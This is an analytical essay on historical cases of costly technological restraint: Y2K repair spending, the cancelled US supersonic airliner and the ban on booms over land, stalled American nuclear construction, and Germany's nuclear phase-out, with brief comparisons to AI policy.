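In November 1999, Commerce Secretary William Daley defended the expense of the repairs, saying that "the potential cost of not doing anything was far greater," according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). His department had not estimated that cost. When very little went wrong in January, people could take that as proof either that the repairs had worked or that they had been a waste.

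Sceptics argued that countries that did little came through as well as countries that spent heavily, so much of the spending on repairs had achieved nothing. American intelligence analysts had warned beforehand that Russia's failures could be larger and last longer than any other country's. State Department reporting suggested that China was less prepared than other large trading partners of the United States, including in some of its power plants. Japan and Germany had started late. None of the four countries suffered serious disruption.

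Defenders replied that the less prepared countries also had less to repair. Brown and Campbell had noted that China used few computers outside its coastal cities, and the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, Roger Ferguson, had said that the banks furthest behind were generally in countries that relied least on technology. Their staff were used to breakdowns and could go back to working by hand. Late starters also benefited from other people's work. Once a software company had corrected its product, customers everywhere could install the new version, and multinational companies repaired their foreign branches along with their offices at home. Those who began in 1999 had better tools and knew which kinds of equipment were safe.

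These replies explain Russia and China better than they explain the United States. Schools, health care providers and small businesses there were among the least prepared, and they used the same kinds of computers as everyone else. About one business in ten planned to leave equipment with embedded chips alone and repair whatever broke. These organisations also had few serious problems. Most companies had already met some date errors before 2000, because their software was handling dates in the new year, and reports suggested that they had corrected them quickly. IDC had forecast that only 0.2% of the faults would threaten a company's essential operations.

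Some of the spending was probably also excessive because fear of lawsuits made companies cautious about saying they were ready. In one survey, 22% said they were better prepared than their lawyers allowed them to admit. Brown and Campbell thought this led the companies' customers and suppliers to take unnecessary precautions. Regulators, journalists and consultants also pushed companies to do more than they would have chosen alone.

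The sceptics' case is weaker for banks, telephone networks and power companies, where a fault could have spread to other organisations. Tests of some power plants had found date errors that could force a shutdown if left uncorrected. No country that depended heavily on computers left such systems unrepaired, so the comparisons cannot show what would have happened without the repairs. The essential repairs were probably worth making, and organisations could probably have left many of the others until something broke. Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion was spent on each kind.

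### Why companies paid without being forced

No law required most American companies to repair their computers. General Motors and Procter & Gamble each reported spending about $600 million, and American banks together spent more than $9 billion. A company that left its computers unrepaired risked losing its own orders, records and customers. A repair was worth paying for if it cost less than the expected loss, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage. The company also kept the working system and sometimes gained new equipment that it would have bought later anyway.

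A company's decision about how much to spend on Year 2000 repairs depended on its market. A company with many competitors could not raise its prices to cover the expense, so it had reason to repair its most important systems and accept some risk with the rest. In industries with a few large firms, each firm watched the others, because they could pass the cost on to customers if they all paid it. Electricity and telephone companies often had no competitors, but their regulators might let them charge customers for repairs and would blame them for failures.

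Companies had their own reasons to repair their computers, but they would not normally take into account the harm that a breakdown might do to others, so governments and industry groups publicised the problem. Congress also passed two laws, neither of which required repairs. The first, in 1998, encouraged companies to share information about their readiness and repairs, and the second, in 1999, limited lawsuits against those making an honest effort to fix the problem.

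Some companies chose restraint for a short time. Air Vietnam, a small airline whose old aircraft nobody had certified as free of date errors, decided not to fly on 31 December or 1 January. It probably judged that checking the aircraft would cost more than two days of flights would earn. Hotels and taxi drivers who relied on its passengers also lost business. Late in 1999, many larger companies stopped installing new systems to avoid disturbing those they had just tested, which slowed IBM's sales of complex systems. Brown and Campbell expected the postponed spending to return in 2000, so the pause only delayed the companies' new equipment by some months.

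Companies have no such incentive to pay for asteroid surveys. A company cannot protect only its own factories, and anyone who pays for a survey protects everybody else for free. That leaves the work to governments, which have many other uses for the money. NASA spent $485 million on planetary defence from 2008 to 2019, less than General Motors alone spent on Year 2000 repairs.

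## The American supersonic airliner and the ban on booms over land

Refrigerators kept working without CFCs, but nothing could have replaced the supersonic airliner, a passenger aircraft that flies faster than sound. In 1963 the US government started a programme to build one. Congress stopped funding it in 1971, before any aircraft had flown, and in 1973 the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over the United States.

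### What the backers promised

On 4 June 1963 the airline Pan American ordered six Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing together. The next day President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would build a better one. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) recounts that Kennedy expected the aircraft to preserve American leadership in aviation, expand exports and create jobs. The Soviet Union was also building a supersonic airliner, the Tu-144. Under the limits Kennedy set for the American project, manufacturers would pay a quarter of the development cost, the government would pay at most $750 million, and the programme would end if the aircraft could not make money.

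Officials wanted a larger and faster aircraft than Concorde. It would carry 298 passengers at nearly three times the speed of sound, while Concorde would carry 128 at about twice the speed of sound. Backers forecast sales of about 500 aircraft by 1990, at roughly $40 million each, for a total of $20 billion.

Airlines ordered 122 of the planes, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopaedia of Washington State, but the orders committed them to very little. Pan American and Trans World Airlines paid $100,000 for each place in the queue, and at that rate all 122 would have cost about $12 million. Most American airlines had only recently begun to profit from their ordinary jets, and many did not want to replace them so soon. Manufacturers were also wary. In December 1963 two financial advisers who sympathised with the industry's complaints about the risk recommended that the government pay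 90% of the development cost instead of 75%.

Boeing won the contract in 1966 with a design whose wings swivelled in flight. Government and airline evaluators expected these wings to make the aircraft quieter near airports and cheaper to run if it had to fly below the speed of sound over land. But the wings made the aircraft too heavy, and in January 1969 Boeing proposed a fixed wing instead, giving up much of the advantage that had won it the contract.

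### The objections

A supersonic aircraft pushes air aside so abruptly that it creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole route. Engineers measure its strength in pounds per square foot of overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure. Larger and heavier aircraft make stronger booms, and Boeing's design weighed nearly 700,000 pounds. In 1963 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the design competition, specified limits of 2 pounds per square foot during acceleration and 1.5 at cruising speed.

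The government tested how well people would tolerate sonic booms. For five months in 1964, military jets flew supersonically over Oklahoma City about eight times a day, in daylight, and the government gradually increased the strength of the booms. The 1,254 flights brought 15,452 complaints and 4,901 damage claims. By November 1969 the government had paid $123,070, and claims for another $128,788 were still pending. By the end of the tests, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with eight booms a day.

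The tests probably understated the problem. The jets made weaker booms than the airliner would have, they flew on a regular schedule, and they did not fly at night. But opponents of the airliner had a reason to complain while officials were counting complaints.

Physical damage was a small part of the cost. Bell cites calculations from the tests that put damage payments at $400 to $700 per million person-booms (one person exposed to one boom). At that rate, if airliners had exposed 20 million people to ten booms a day, payments would have been $29 million to $51 million a year. These payments covered damage such as broken windows, but many residents objected to the noise itself. Some damage could not be repaired. In 1966 a boom from a military jet brought an estimated 80 tons of rock down on ancient cliff dwellings at Canyon de Chelly in Arizona.

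People near airports worried about engine noise. Other critics worried about the stratosphere, where the aircraft would cruise. Air there mixes so slowly that exhaust could remain for years, and scientists feared that it would change the climate or destroy ozone, sixteen years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They could not say how large the effect would be. Much of the early concern was about water vapour. The chemist Harold Johnston published his influential warning about nitrogen oxides in August 1971, after Congress had voted. Bell thought only years of flights by a whole fleet could settle the question, and by then the damage might have been done.

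The economic objection came from inside the government. In 1969 President Richard Nixon received two unfavourable reviews of the programme. A panel under the physicist Richard Garwin warned that getting the aircraft into production could cost $3 billion to $5 billion on top of the prototypes, and that the aircraft might not achieve the intended range, payload or operating costs. The panel advised the government to stop funding the programme, since private investors showed so little enthusiasm for it. Nixon continued anyway, and his administration kept the panel's report secret until August 1971.

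### Congress stops paying

The Senate voted against further funding in December 1970, but the two chambers then agreed to keep the project going until March 1971. The final votes were close, except for the last one.

| Date in 1971 | Chamber | Vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | House | 215–204 | Refused further funding |
| 24 March | Senate | 51–46 | Refused to restore $134 million for two prototypes |
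| 12 May | House | 201–195 | Voted to resume funding |
| 19 May | Senate | 58–37 | Removed $85.3 million for continued development |

Nixon personally lobbied uncommitted senators before the March vote, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. After the House reversed itself in May, he praised it for acting on behalf of thousands of workers and repeated his pledge not to begin production until the environmental concerns were settled.

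Bell puts spending at nearly $1 billion. NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*, from the day of the Senate's March vote, gives what appears to be $864 million over seven years. The higher figure is a little under 0.1% of American GDP in 1971. In 1963, officials had expected the whole prototype programme to cost about that much, but neither prototype was finished.

The cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs, a small part of the collapse in aerospace employment that people in Seattle called the Boeing Bust. Boeing's workforce in the area fell from about 100,000 in the late 1960s to under 40,000 in 1971. The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* attributes the company's troubles to a recession that dried up airliner orders while spending on the military and the Apollo moon programme was falling. Most of Seattle's unemployment would have happened even if development of the airliner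 had continued.

Congress could end the American supersonic airliner project by refusing to fund it, because the government was paying for most of the work. It did not forbid anyone to build such a plane, and it did not have to inspect factories or punish anyone. The administration talked of finding private capital at home and abroad, but no investor took over the project. Withholding government money would not stop an industry that raises its own, as the leading AI companies do.

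### The ban

In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. It said it limited speed instead of noise because researchers had not been able to identify an acceptable level of boom. A 1978 rule also prohibited supersonic airliners flying to or from American airports from causing booms that reached the coast while the planes were still over the sea.

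The ban came in 1973, two years after the American project ended, so it affected only foreign airliners and American manufacturers had almost no stake in it. The FAA had organised the design competition for the American airliner, and officials might have found the ban harder to adopt if Boeing had been about to deliver one.

### What the country gave up

The value of the airliner depends mostly on how many aircraft airlines would have bought. If they had bought all 500, flown each one three times a day, and filled 60% of the seats, they would have carried about 98 million passengers a year. Concorde saved passengers between New York and London about three and a half hours. If every passenger had saved that much and valued an hour at $10, almost three times the average American wage in 1971, the time saved would have been worth about $3.4 billion a year, or 0.3% of American GDP.

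That estimate is generous because it ignores the cost of building the aircraft and the extra fuel they would have burned, and it assumes enough long journeys to fill the planes. With a fleet of 14, the number of Concordes that entered airline service, the same calculation gives only about $96 million a year.

Concorde's makers sold far fewer aircraft than they had hoped. They built 20, including prototypes, and 14 entered airline service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France. Development cost the two governments more than £1 billion, several times the 1962 estimate of at most £170 million. That is over £70 million for each aircraft in service, not counting the cost of building it. British Airways later made an operating profit on its Concordes, but taxpayers had already paid for their development.

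The same calculation applies to the American airliner. If its makers had spread the Garwin panel's $3 billion to $5 billion over 500 aircraft, each sale would have had to recover $6 million to $10 million. Over the 122 aircraft that airlines had reserved, the figure would have been $25 million to $41 million, which at the upper end is as much as the expected price of the aircraft. Over 14 aircraft, it would have been about $214 million to $357 million.

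### Whether the ban killed a profitable industry

Supporters of supersonic travel blame the ban for much of this failure. Concorde could not fly at full speed over the American mainland or much of Europe, which left little except the routes from London and Paris to New York. *Concorde-Erbe* (2026), an article in the Swiss newspaper *Blick*, finds it unsurprising that production ended in 1979 after 16 aircraft, not counting the prototypes. Fewer routes meant fewer sales over which to spread the cost of development, which kept each aircraft expensive.

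The ban may also have discouraged quieter designs. A company that built an aircraft with a barely audible boom still could not have used it for ordinary commercial flights at supersonic speed over the country. In 1973 the FAA anticipated that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might become possible, and it left room for tests, but it didn't set a noise limit that engineers could aim for. It proposed takeoff and landing limits for future supersonic aircraft in 1990, then withdrew them in 1994 for lack of research.

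The case that Congress avoided a bad investment is stronger for the 1970s. The Garwin panel reached its conclusion before the ban existed, and private investors were already unwilling to take the risk. Concorde could fly at full speed across the North Atlantic, probably its best market, and still attracted no airlines beyond those of the two countries that built it. Oil prices rose sharply in 1973 and 1974, which hurt an aircraft that burned so much fuel. The Soviet Union had no ban, and its airline flew the Tu-144 on a long route over land, but carried passengers on it for only about seven months. The Tu-144 was unreliable, so its failure is weaker evidence about demand than Concorde's.

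Investors might have been more willing to fund the American airliner if they had expected it to fly supersonically between New York and Los Angeles. The evaluators who chose Boeing's design in 1966 were already considering that it might have to slow down over land. Still, supersonic flights on such routes would have exposed millions of people to booms every day, and the calculation should include the cost to them as much as the time passengers would have saved.

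Cancelling the airliner in 1971 probably saved the country money. The cost of keeping the ban on booms over land for half a century is much less certain, because nobody knows what quieter aircraft companies would have developed if the FAA had set a noise limit instead, for example in 1990.

### Lifting the ban

In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025. The agency missed the deadline and published its proposal in July 2026. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026) would allow civil supersonic flight if the overpressure on the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a fourteenth of the 1963 limit for cruising. The agency calls a complete ban "an unnecessary restraint on the growth of the U.S. aviation sector". However, its summary of costs and benefits quantifies only one saving, $2.4 million in processing flight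 permits, and the agency does not estimate what the ban has cost.

The new limit relies on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so when an aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound, the shock waves bend upwards before they reach the surface. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025 with a small test aircraft, the XB-1. The technique depends on the weather and limits speed. Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would use it over land at up to Mach 1.3 and fly at Mach 1.7 over the ocean. Mach 1.3 would cut cruising time by about a third compared with an ordinary jet at about Mach 0.85.

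NASA is trying a different approach with the X-59, an experimental aircraft whose long nose and unusual shape should reduce the boom to a quiet thump. It first flew in October 2025 and broke the sound barrier in June 2026. By late October it had reached Mach 1.53, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026). NASA still has to measure the aircraft's noise and then fly it over communities to learn how people react, as the Oklahoma City tests did with louder booms. The FAA's proposal would bar aircraft of this kind from regular service over land if their thump exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot.

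The proposal does not yet allow airlines to carry passengers at supersonic speed over the country. The FAA must also set noise standards for takeoff and landing, and it aims to finish both rules by mid-2027. A bill requiring the agency to allow boomless flights passed the House in March 2026, and Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reported at the end of June that the bill was pending in the Senate. Environmental and anti-noise groups have signalled they will oppose the FAA's proposal.

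Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders from United Airlines, American Airlines and Japan Airlines, about as many as the American airliner had in the 1960s. Like the earlier orders, these are conditional, although the airlines have paid non-refundable deposits of undisclosed size. Boom plans for its airliner, Overture, to carry passengers in 2029, but United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026 that "It's not going to happen in '29", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Boom's factory in North Carolina, completed in 2024 with more than $50 million of state money, has been mostly idle.

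Established engine makers have also been reluctant to work on the airliner. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to take its place, so Boom is building its own engine. It ran the engine's core for the first time in November 2026, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). The engine makers turned Boom down while the ban was still firmly in place, so their refusal is weak evidence of what they would do without it. Boom intends to help pay for the airliner by selling gas turbines with the same core to AI data centres, but in September it lost its launch customer's $1.25 billion order.

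## Nuclear power: stalled construction in the United States and closure in Germany

Nuclear power, unlike the American supersonic airliner, was a working industry when governments and utilities (the companies that supply electricity) turned away from it. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms rather than burning fuel, and the heat produces steam that drives a generator. From 1975, American utilities ordered almost no reactors, and people still disagree about how much safety regulation contributed. The German government ordered working reactors to close.

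### Orders, forecasts and cancellations

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and in 1957 it limited what they would owe after an accident. Planners expected nuclear electricity to be cheap, since the fuel would cost very little, and to reduce the need for imported oil. Westinghouse and General Electric sold several early plants at fixed prices. The government economists Gielecki and Hewlett wrote in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that the manufacturers absorbed large unexpected costs on these sales, but that the sales made reactors a commercial product. The yearly counts below come from the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, published by the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency.

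| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 |
| 1965–1971 | 116 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 |
| Total | 259 | 124 |

U.S. utilities completed none of the 41 reactors they ordered after 1973. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* puts total cancelled U.S. nuclear capacity at 172 gigawatts, more than the country now operates. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.

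In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, predicted that the United States would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The country had 98 gigawatts in 2000, less than an eighth of the low forecast. In 1973 the commission expected reactors to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%.

Even so, utilities had invested heavily in nuclear power. Gielecki and Hewlett valued all American nuclear plants at about $156 billion in 1992, or 47% of the value of the country's generating equipment and about 2.4% of that year's GDP. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) estimates that utilities had spent about $10 billion on the 100 reactors they cancelled by the end of 1982, or about 0.3% of that year's GDP. Of that $10 billion, $4.2 billion went to six reactors owned by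 public utilities. According to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the owner of another plant, in Washington State, had invested $2.1 billion and completed 60% of the work before deferring it, perhaps permanently.

When a utility abandoned a plant, state regulators usually let it recover the cost from its customers over about ten years without earning a return on it, and the utility deducted the loss from its taxable income. The Energy Information Administration estimated that under those terms investors bore about 28% of the cost, customers 30% and taxpayers 43%. The tax deduction also gave utilities a reason to abandon plants at a later stage of construction than they otherwise would have.

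### How safety rules raised the cost

Reactors that utilities began building in 1966 and 1967 cost an average of $623 per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars and without interest. Those begun in 1976 and 1977 cost $2,132, about 3.4 times as much. At the start of construction, utilities had expected to pay $298 and $794, respectively.

Some of the increase came from safety rules that changed during construction. Meeting a new requirement costs much more in a half-finished building than at the design stage, because workers may have to tear out equipment and install it again. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators then stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and required evacuation plans before any new plant could open.

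Delay makes a plant more expensive even if the amount of work stays the same. If a utility spends $1 billion evenly over five years and borrows at 10%, interest adds about $280 million by the time the plant opens. If the same spending takes twelve years, interest adds about $870 million. The utility also cannot sell the plant's electricity in the meantime and may have to buy electricity elsewhere.

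Higher costs lead to fewer orders, and fewer orders give builders less chance to learn. Economists measure this with the learning rate, the fraction by which the cost per unit falls each time the total amount ever built doubles. If C is the cost per kilowatt and X is the total capacity built so far, they fit the curve

C = a × X^b

to past data, where a and b are constants. The learning rate is 1 − 2^b, so a cost that falls as X grows gives a positive rate. Take a learning rate of 23% and a reactor that costs $1,000 per kilowatt when builders have installed 32 gigawatts. At 64 gigawatts the cost is $770, at 128 it is $593, at 256 it is $457 and at 512 it is $352. A negative rate means that costs rise with experience. At −23%, the same four doublings would take the cost from $1,000 to nearly $2,300.

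American utilities also gave themselves little chance to learn, because they moved to much larger reactors before they had much experience with small ones and had most of them custom-built. Larger plants should have cost less per kilowatt, but they took so much longer to build that the cost of the delays outweighed the savings.

Regulation raised running costs too. The average plant employed 150 people in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990. In 1978 a typical single-reactor plant had one oversight worker for every 23 people directly producing electricity, and by 1990 it had nearly one for each. Adjusted for inflation, operating and maintenance costs per kilowatt rose 12% a year from 1974 to 1984. By 1992 nuclear plants cost about as much to run as fossil fuel plants, even though nuclear fuel was much cheaper.

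Some of this spending improved the plants. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from 7.4 per reactor in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. American reactors generated 57% of their maximum possible output in 1987 and nearly 71% in 1992. Gielecki and Hewlett attribute part of the improvement to the industry's own reforms and to state regulators who rewarded good performance.

### Whether regulation stopped construction

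Some people who want to slow AI regard American nuclear power as proof that regulation can stop a technology. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a blog post from AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, attributes the halt in construction to a "regulatory ratchet" that tightened until new plants no longer made economic sense. It argues that the rest of the economy kept growing, so a halt in one field need not be a disaster.

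The decline in US reactor orders began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities had deferred 70 reactors by September 1974, which the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* attributes to falling demand for electricity and the difficulty of raising money during high inflation. Orders fell from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975, and utilities had cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978.

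Demand for electricity had grown by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, doubling about every nine years. From 1974 to 1993 it grew by 2.9% a year, a rate that doubles demand every 24 years. Utilities that had ordered reactors for the faster growth no longer needed many of them. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) listed slower growth in demand and trouble with financing ahead of a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system. It also listed construction problems, including low productivity and a shortage of skilled workers.

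The utilities' explanations for the 100 cancellations up to 1982 are similar. They blamed lower forecasts of demand for about half and said that a shortage of capital caused or contributed to 44. They said regulation contributed to 37, but never gave it as the only reason. They cancelled 18 at least partly because other power sources had become cheaper, and had to cancel six because state authorities refused permission. Nuclear safety rules cannot explain why utilities also cancelled 39 fossil-fuel generating units, which together had about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors.

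Managers had a reason to blame the economy instead of themselves. Gielecki and Hewlett found that even when plants were 90% complete, utilities underestimated the final cost by about 14%. In February 1985 Forbes magazine called the nuclear programme the "largest managerial disaster in business history", according to History Draft's *Nuclear Power*. The industry could also be expected to blame its regulators, but the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* gives cheaper gas and construction delays as the main reasons nobody started a new plant for over three decades.

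Regulation could still have mattered a great deal without being the only cause of any cancellation. Longer and less predictable construction made lenders more cautious, made it harder to match a plant to future demand, and removed much of nuclear power's cost advantage over coal. The Energy Information Administration judged that many of the cancelled plants would have benefited the country if utilities had finished them, mainly by replacing electricity from oil and gas. Many of the plants could therefore have been useful even with slower growth in demand.

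Comparing countries helps to separate American rules from other causes. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) calculated learning rates for seven countries that together had built 58% of all power reactors. He split each country's history at the point where costs began to rise, which was the late 1960s in the United States and a few years later elsewhere. South Korea began building only in 1972, so it has no rate for the earlier period.

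| Country | Early learning rate | Later learning rate | Later rate, counting only the country's own reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% | −102% |
| Germany | 28% | −82% | −62% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% | −35% |
| India | 7% | −54% | −8% |
| France | 34% | −28% | −10% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% | −20% |
| South Korea | – | 33% | 12% |

The first two columns of rates measure experience by the capacity built worldwide. The last column counts only domestic capacity, which makes the increases in France and India look much smaller and South Korea's improvement less impressive.

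American costs rose fastest, which fits the claim that something about American regulation or management was unusually bad. But costs also rose in France, where one state-owned utility built the same few designs repeatedly. Lang suggests that the United States influenced other countries for the worse. Or reactors may have become harder to build everywhere as they grew larger and engineers discovered more ways for them to fail. Rising costs were not inevitable, since South Korea was building reactors for about $2,000 per kilowatt in 2015, while the American cost was $3,881 and the French $4,797. Two groups of researchers have disputed the underlying cost data collected by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, who have published a reply.

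American regulation probably made reactors slower and more expensive to build, and this did the most harm once growth in electricity demand slowed. Utilities would still have cancelled many of their early-1970s orders without the new rules, so only part of society's loss from not building those plants is a cost of restraint.

### Lang's estimate of the forgone benefit

Lang also asked what the world would have gained if nuclear power had kept growing as it did in its early years. He compared actual construction up to 2015 with two hypothetical histories. In the steady case, countries kept opening 30 gigawatts of reactors a year, the average from 1984 to 1986. In the accelerating case, he fitted a curve to construction starts from 1960 to 1976 and extended it to 2015. He assumed electricity demand was the same in every case and that the extra nuclear power replaced coal, then gas once no coal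 was left.

| | Actual | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear capacity operating in 2015, gigawatts | 383 | 1,096 | 2,366 |
| Extra nuclear electricity, terawatt-hours | – | 69,000 | 186,000 |
| Deaths avoided | – | 4.2 million | 9.5 million |
| Carbon dioxide avoided, billions of tonnes | – | 69 | 174 |
| American construction cost in 2015, dollars per kilowatt | 3,881 | 246 | 177 |

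Lang calculated the deaths by assuming that coal power causes 60 more deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) than nuclear power worldwide, mostly through air pollution, and that gas causes 4. In the steady case, multiplying 69,000 terawatt-hours by 60 gives about 4.2 million deaths. For comparison, he cites an estimate by Kharecha and Hansen that the reactors the world did build prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009.

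Lang's steady case would have avoided 273,000 deaths in 2015. If each death avoided is valued at $1 million, a round figure chosen for illustration, the benefit would have been $273 billion, or nearly 0.4% of world output. The accelerating case would have avoided 540,000 deaths, a benefit of about 0.7% of world output. Either benefit would be several times the yearly cost of replacing CFCs.

The weakest assumption is that early learning would have continued. Lang's estimate of construction costs depends on it directly, and his estimate of deaths depends on it indirectly, because countries would have had little reason to build so many reactors unless they stayed cheap. Reactors grew from about 250 megawatts in 1960 to more than 1,000 by the end of the decade, and larger plants tend to cost less per kilowatt, but an industry can make that change only once. Manufacturers' fixed-price sales may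 also have made early plants look cheaper than they were, if the data are the prices utilities paid.

Lang defends the assumption in a note to the journal version, *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone*. He sees no physical or technical reason why costs had to stop falling, and notes that the cost of American air travel fell by 27% per doubling from 1960 to 2013 while flying became much safer. Solar panels have had learning rates of 10% to 47%, but factories make them by the million, while builders assemble large reactors on site, usually only a few at a time. Lang also notes that the cost of American coal plants rose from 1968, but by less than a factor of two, compared with about seven for reactors. Part of the rise in nuclear costs therefore reflected more expensive construction in general.

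Lang's estimate of what the extra electricity would have replaced is also generous. In the accelerating case, nuclear power would have replaced all the world's coal power by 2000, which he concedes is unlikely. Cheaper electricity would have led people to use more of it, so less of the new supply would have replaced coal. He thinks wider access to electricity might have saved more lives in other ways, for example by replacing indoor cooking fires.

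Lang suspects that public fear and the resulting regulation slowed construction, but he did not investigate the cause. His figures are estimates of what the world lost when nuclear power stopped growing, whatever the reason, so they would overstate the cost of restraint even if all his other assumptions were right.

### Germany closes working reactors

The German case avoids most of these problems because the reactors already existed and the cause of their closure is clear. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Germany immediately shut almost half of its reactors and set a 2022 deadline for closing the rest. The last three ran until April 2023.

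Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated the cost of the closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records of power plant operations and a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. They then compared this prediction with actual generation to estimate the resulting air pollution and deaths. A graphic by Winters in *The Unintended Consequences* gives yearly averages that match their findings.

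| Terawatt-hours a year | With the phase-out | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |
| Net exports | 17.2 | 27.4 | −10.2 |

Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost nuclear power. Germany also exported less electricity, so power plants in neighbouring countries generated more. Deaths from power plant pollution rose by an estimated 1,100 a year, from about 7,400 to 8,550, mostly because of the extra hard coal. This estimate drew attention to the study, for example in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020).

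In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated the total cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about $12 billion a year, or 0.3% of German GDP, and attributed over 70% of it to deaths from air pollution. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% to 0.25% of GDP, and deaths still account for most of the cost. The published range is the better estimate because it was peer reviewed.

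In these figures, the extra deaths from hard coal divided by the extra electricity come to about 32 per terawatt-hour, roughly half the rate Lang used for coal worldwide. A higher world average is plausible because Germany has stricter pollution controls than many countries that burn coal. At the German rate, his steady case would have avoided about 2.2 million deaths instead of 4.2 million.

Supporters of the phase-out wanted to avoid a nuclear accident and the burden of storing radioactive waste. The economists concluded that even the largest estimates of those benefits were far smaller than $12 billion a year. Under the lower published range, a smaller accident risk would justify the closures. If an accident would cost €300 billion, a phase-out costing €3 billion a year would break even by preventing one accident a century, and one costing €8 billion a year would break even by preventing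 one about every 40 years. For people who consider a disaster that empties a region worse than the same harm spread thinly across a country, lower odds would justify the closures. Jarvis and colleagues suggest instead that people misjudge the risks of nuclear accidents and air pollution, partly because few know how much harm ordinary air pollution does.

The table has the same amount of renewable electricity with and without the phase-out, which assumes that Germany would have built its wind and solar plants anyway. In that case, they could have replaced coal while the reactors kept running. If the closures instead led Germany to build them faster, the phase-out cost less than the study estimates.

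A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, covers all 17 reactors that Germany had closed since 2011. It also uses hourly generation data, and it estimates avoidable carbon emissions as well as avoidable illness and deaths from air pollution. It finds that the closures increased avoidable emissions. This supports the direction of the earlier result, but the two studies use similar data, so any error in it would affect both. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

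### Clean air had no price

In both countries, coal and gas plants supplied the electricity that reactors would have produced. That electricity was just as useful to consumers, so in that respect nuclear power had a substitute, as CFCs did. But coal and gas plants pollute more than reactors, and most of the benefit the two countries gave up was cleaner air.

Nobody paid reactor owners for the air pollution their plants avoided. By the working paper's estimates, each megawatt-hour lost to Germany's reactor closures would have sold for about $47 and prevented about $160 worth of deaths. The lower published estimates still imply at least €28 of avoided harm per megawatt-hour. An owner deciding whether to keep a reactor open would have counted only the revenue from the sale. Likewise, American utilities comparing coal with nuclear power in the 1970s had no reason to count deaths from coal smoke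 as a cost.

The German closures raised the wholesale price of electricity by about $1.80 per megawatt-hour, or 4%, which comes to about $1 billion a year on Germany's total output. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reported that most electricity producers earned higher profits while consumers paid more. The extra profits were a transfer between Germans, unlike the deaths, which benefited nobody.

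Nuclear power was easier to restrain than one would expect from its value to society, because the people whose lives it would have saved did not know who they were, and the companies that could have lobbied for it could sell electricity from other sources. Reactor owners stood to lose a lot, but their losses were a small part of what society gave up.

### Governments change course

American companies have tried to revive nuclear construction before. By the end of 2011 regulators had received applications for 28 new reactors, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Energy*. Utilities completed only two of them, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, and in 2017 they abandoned two half-built reactors in South Carolina.

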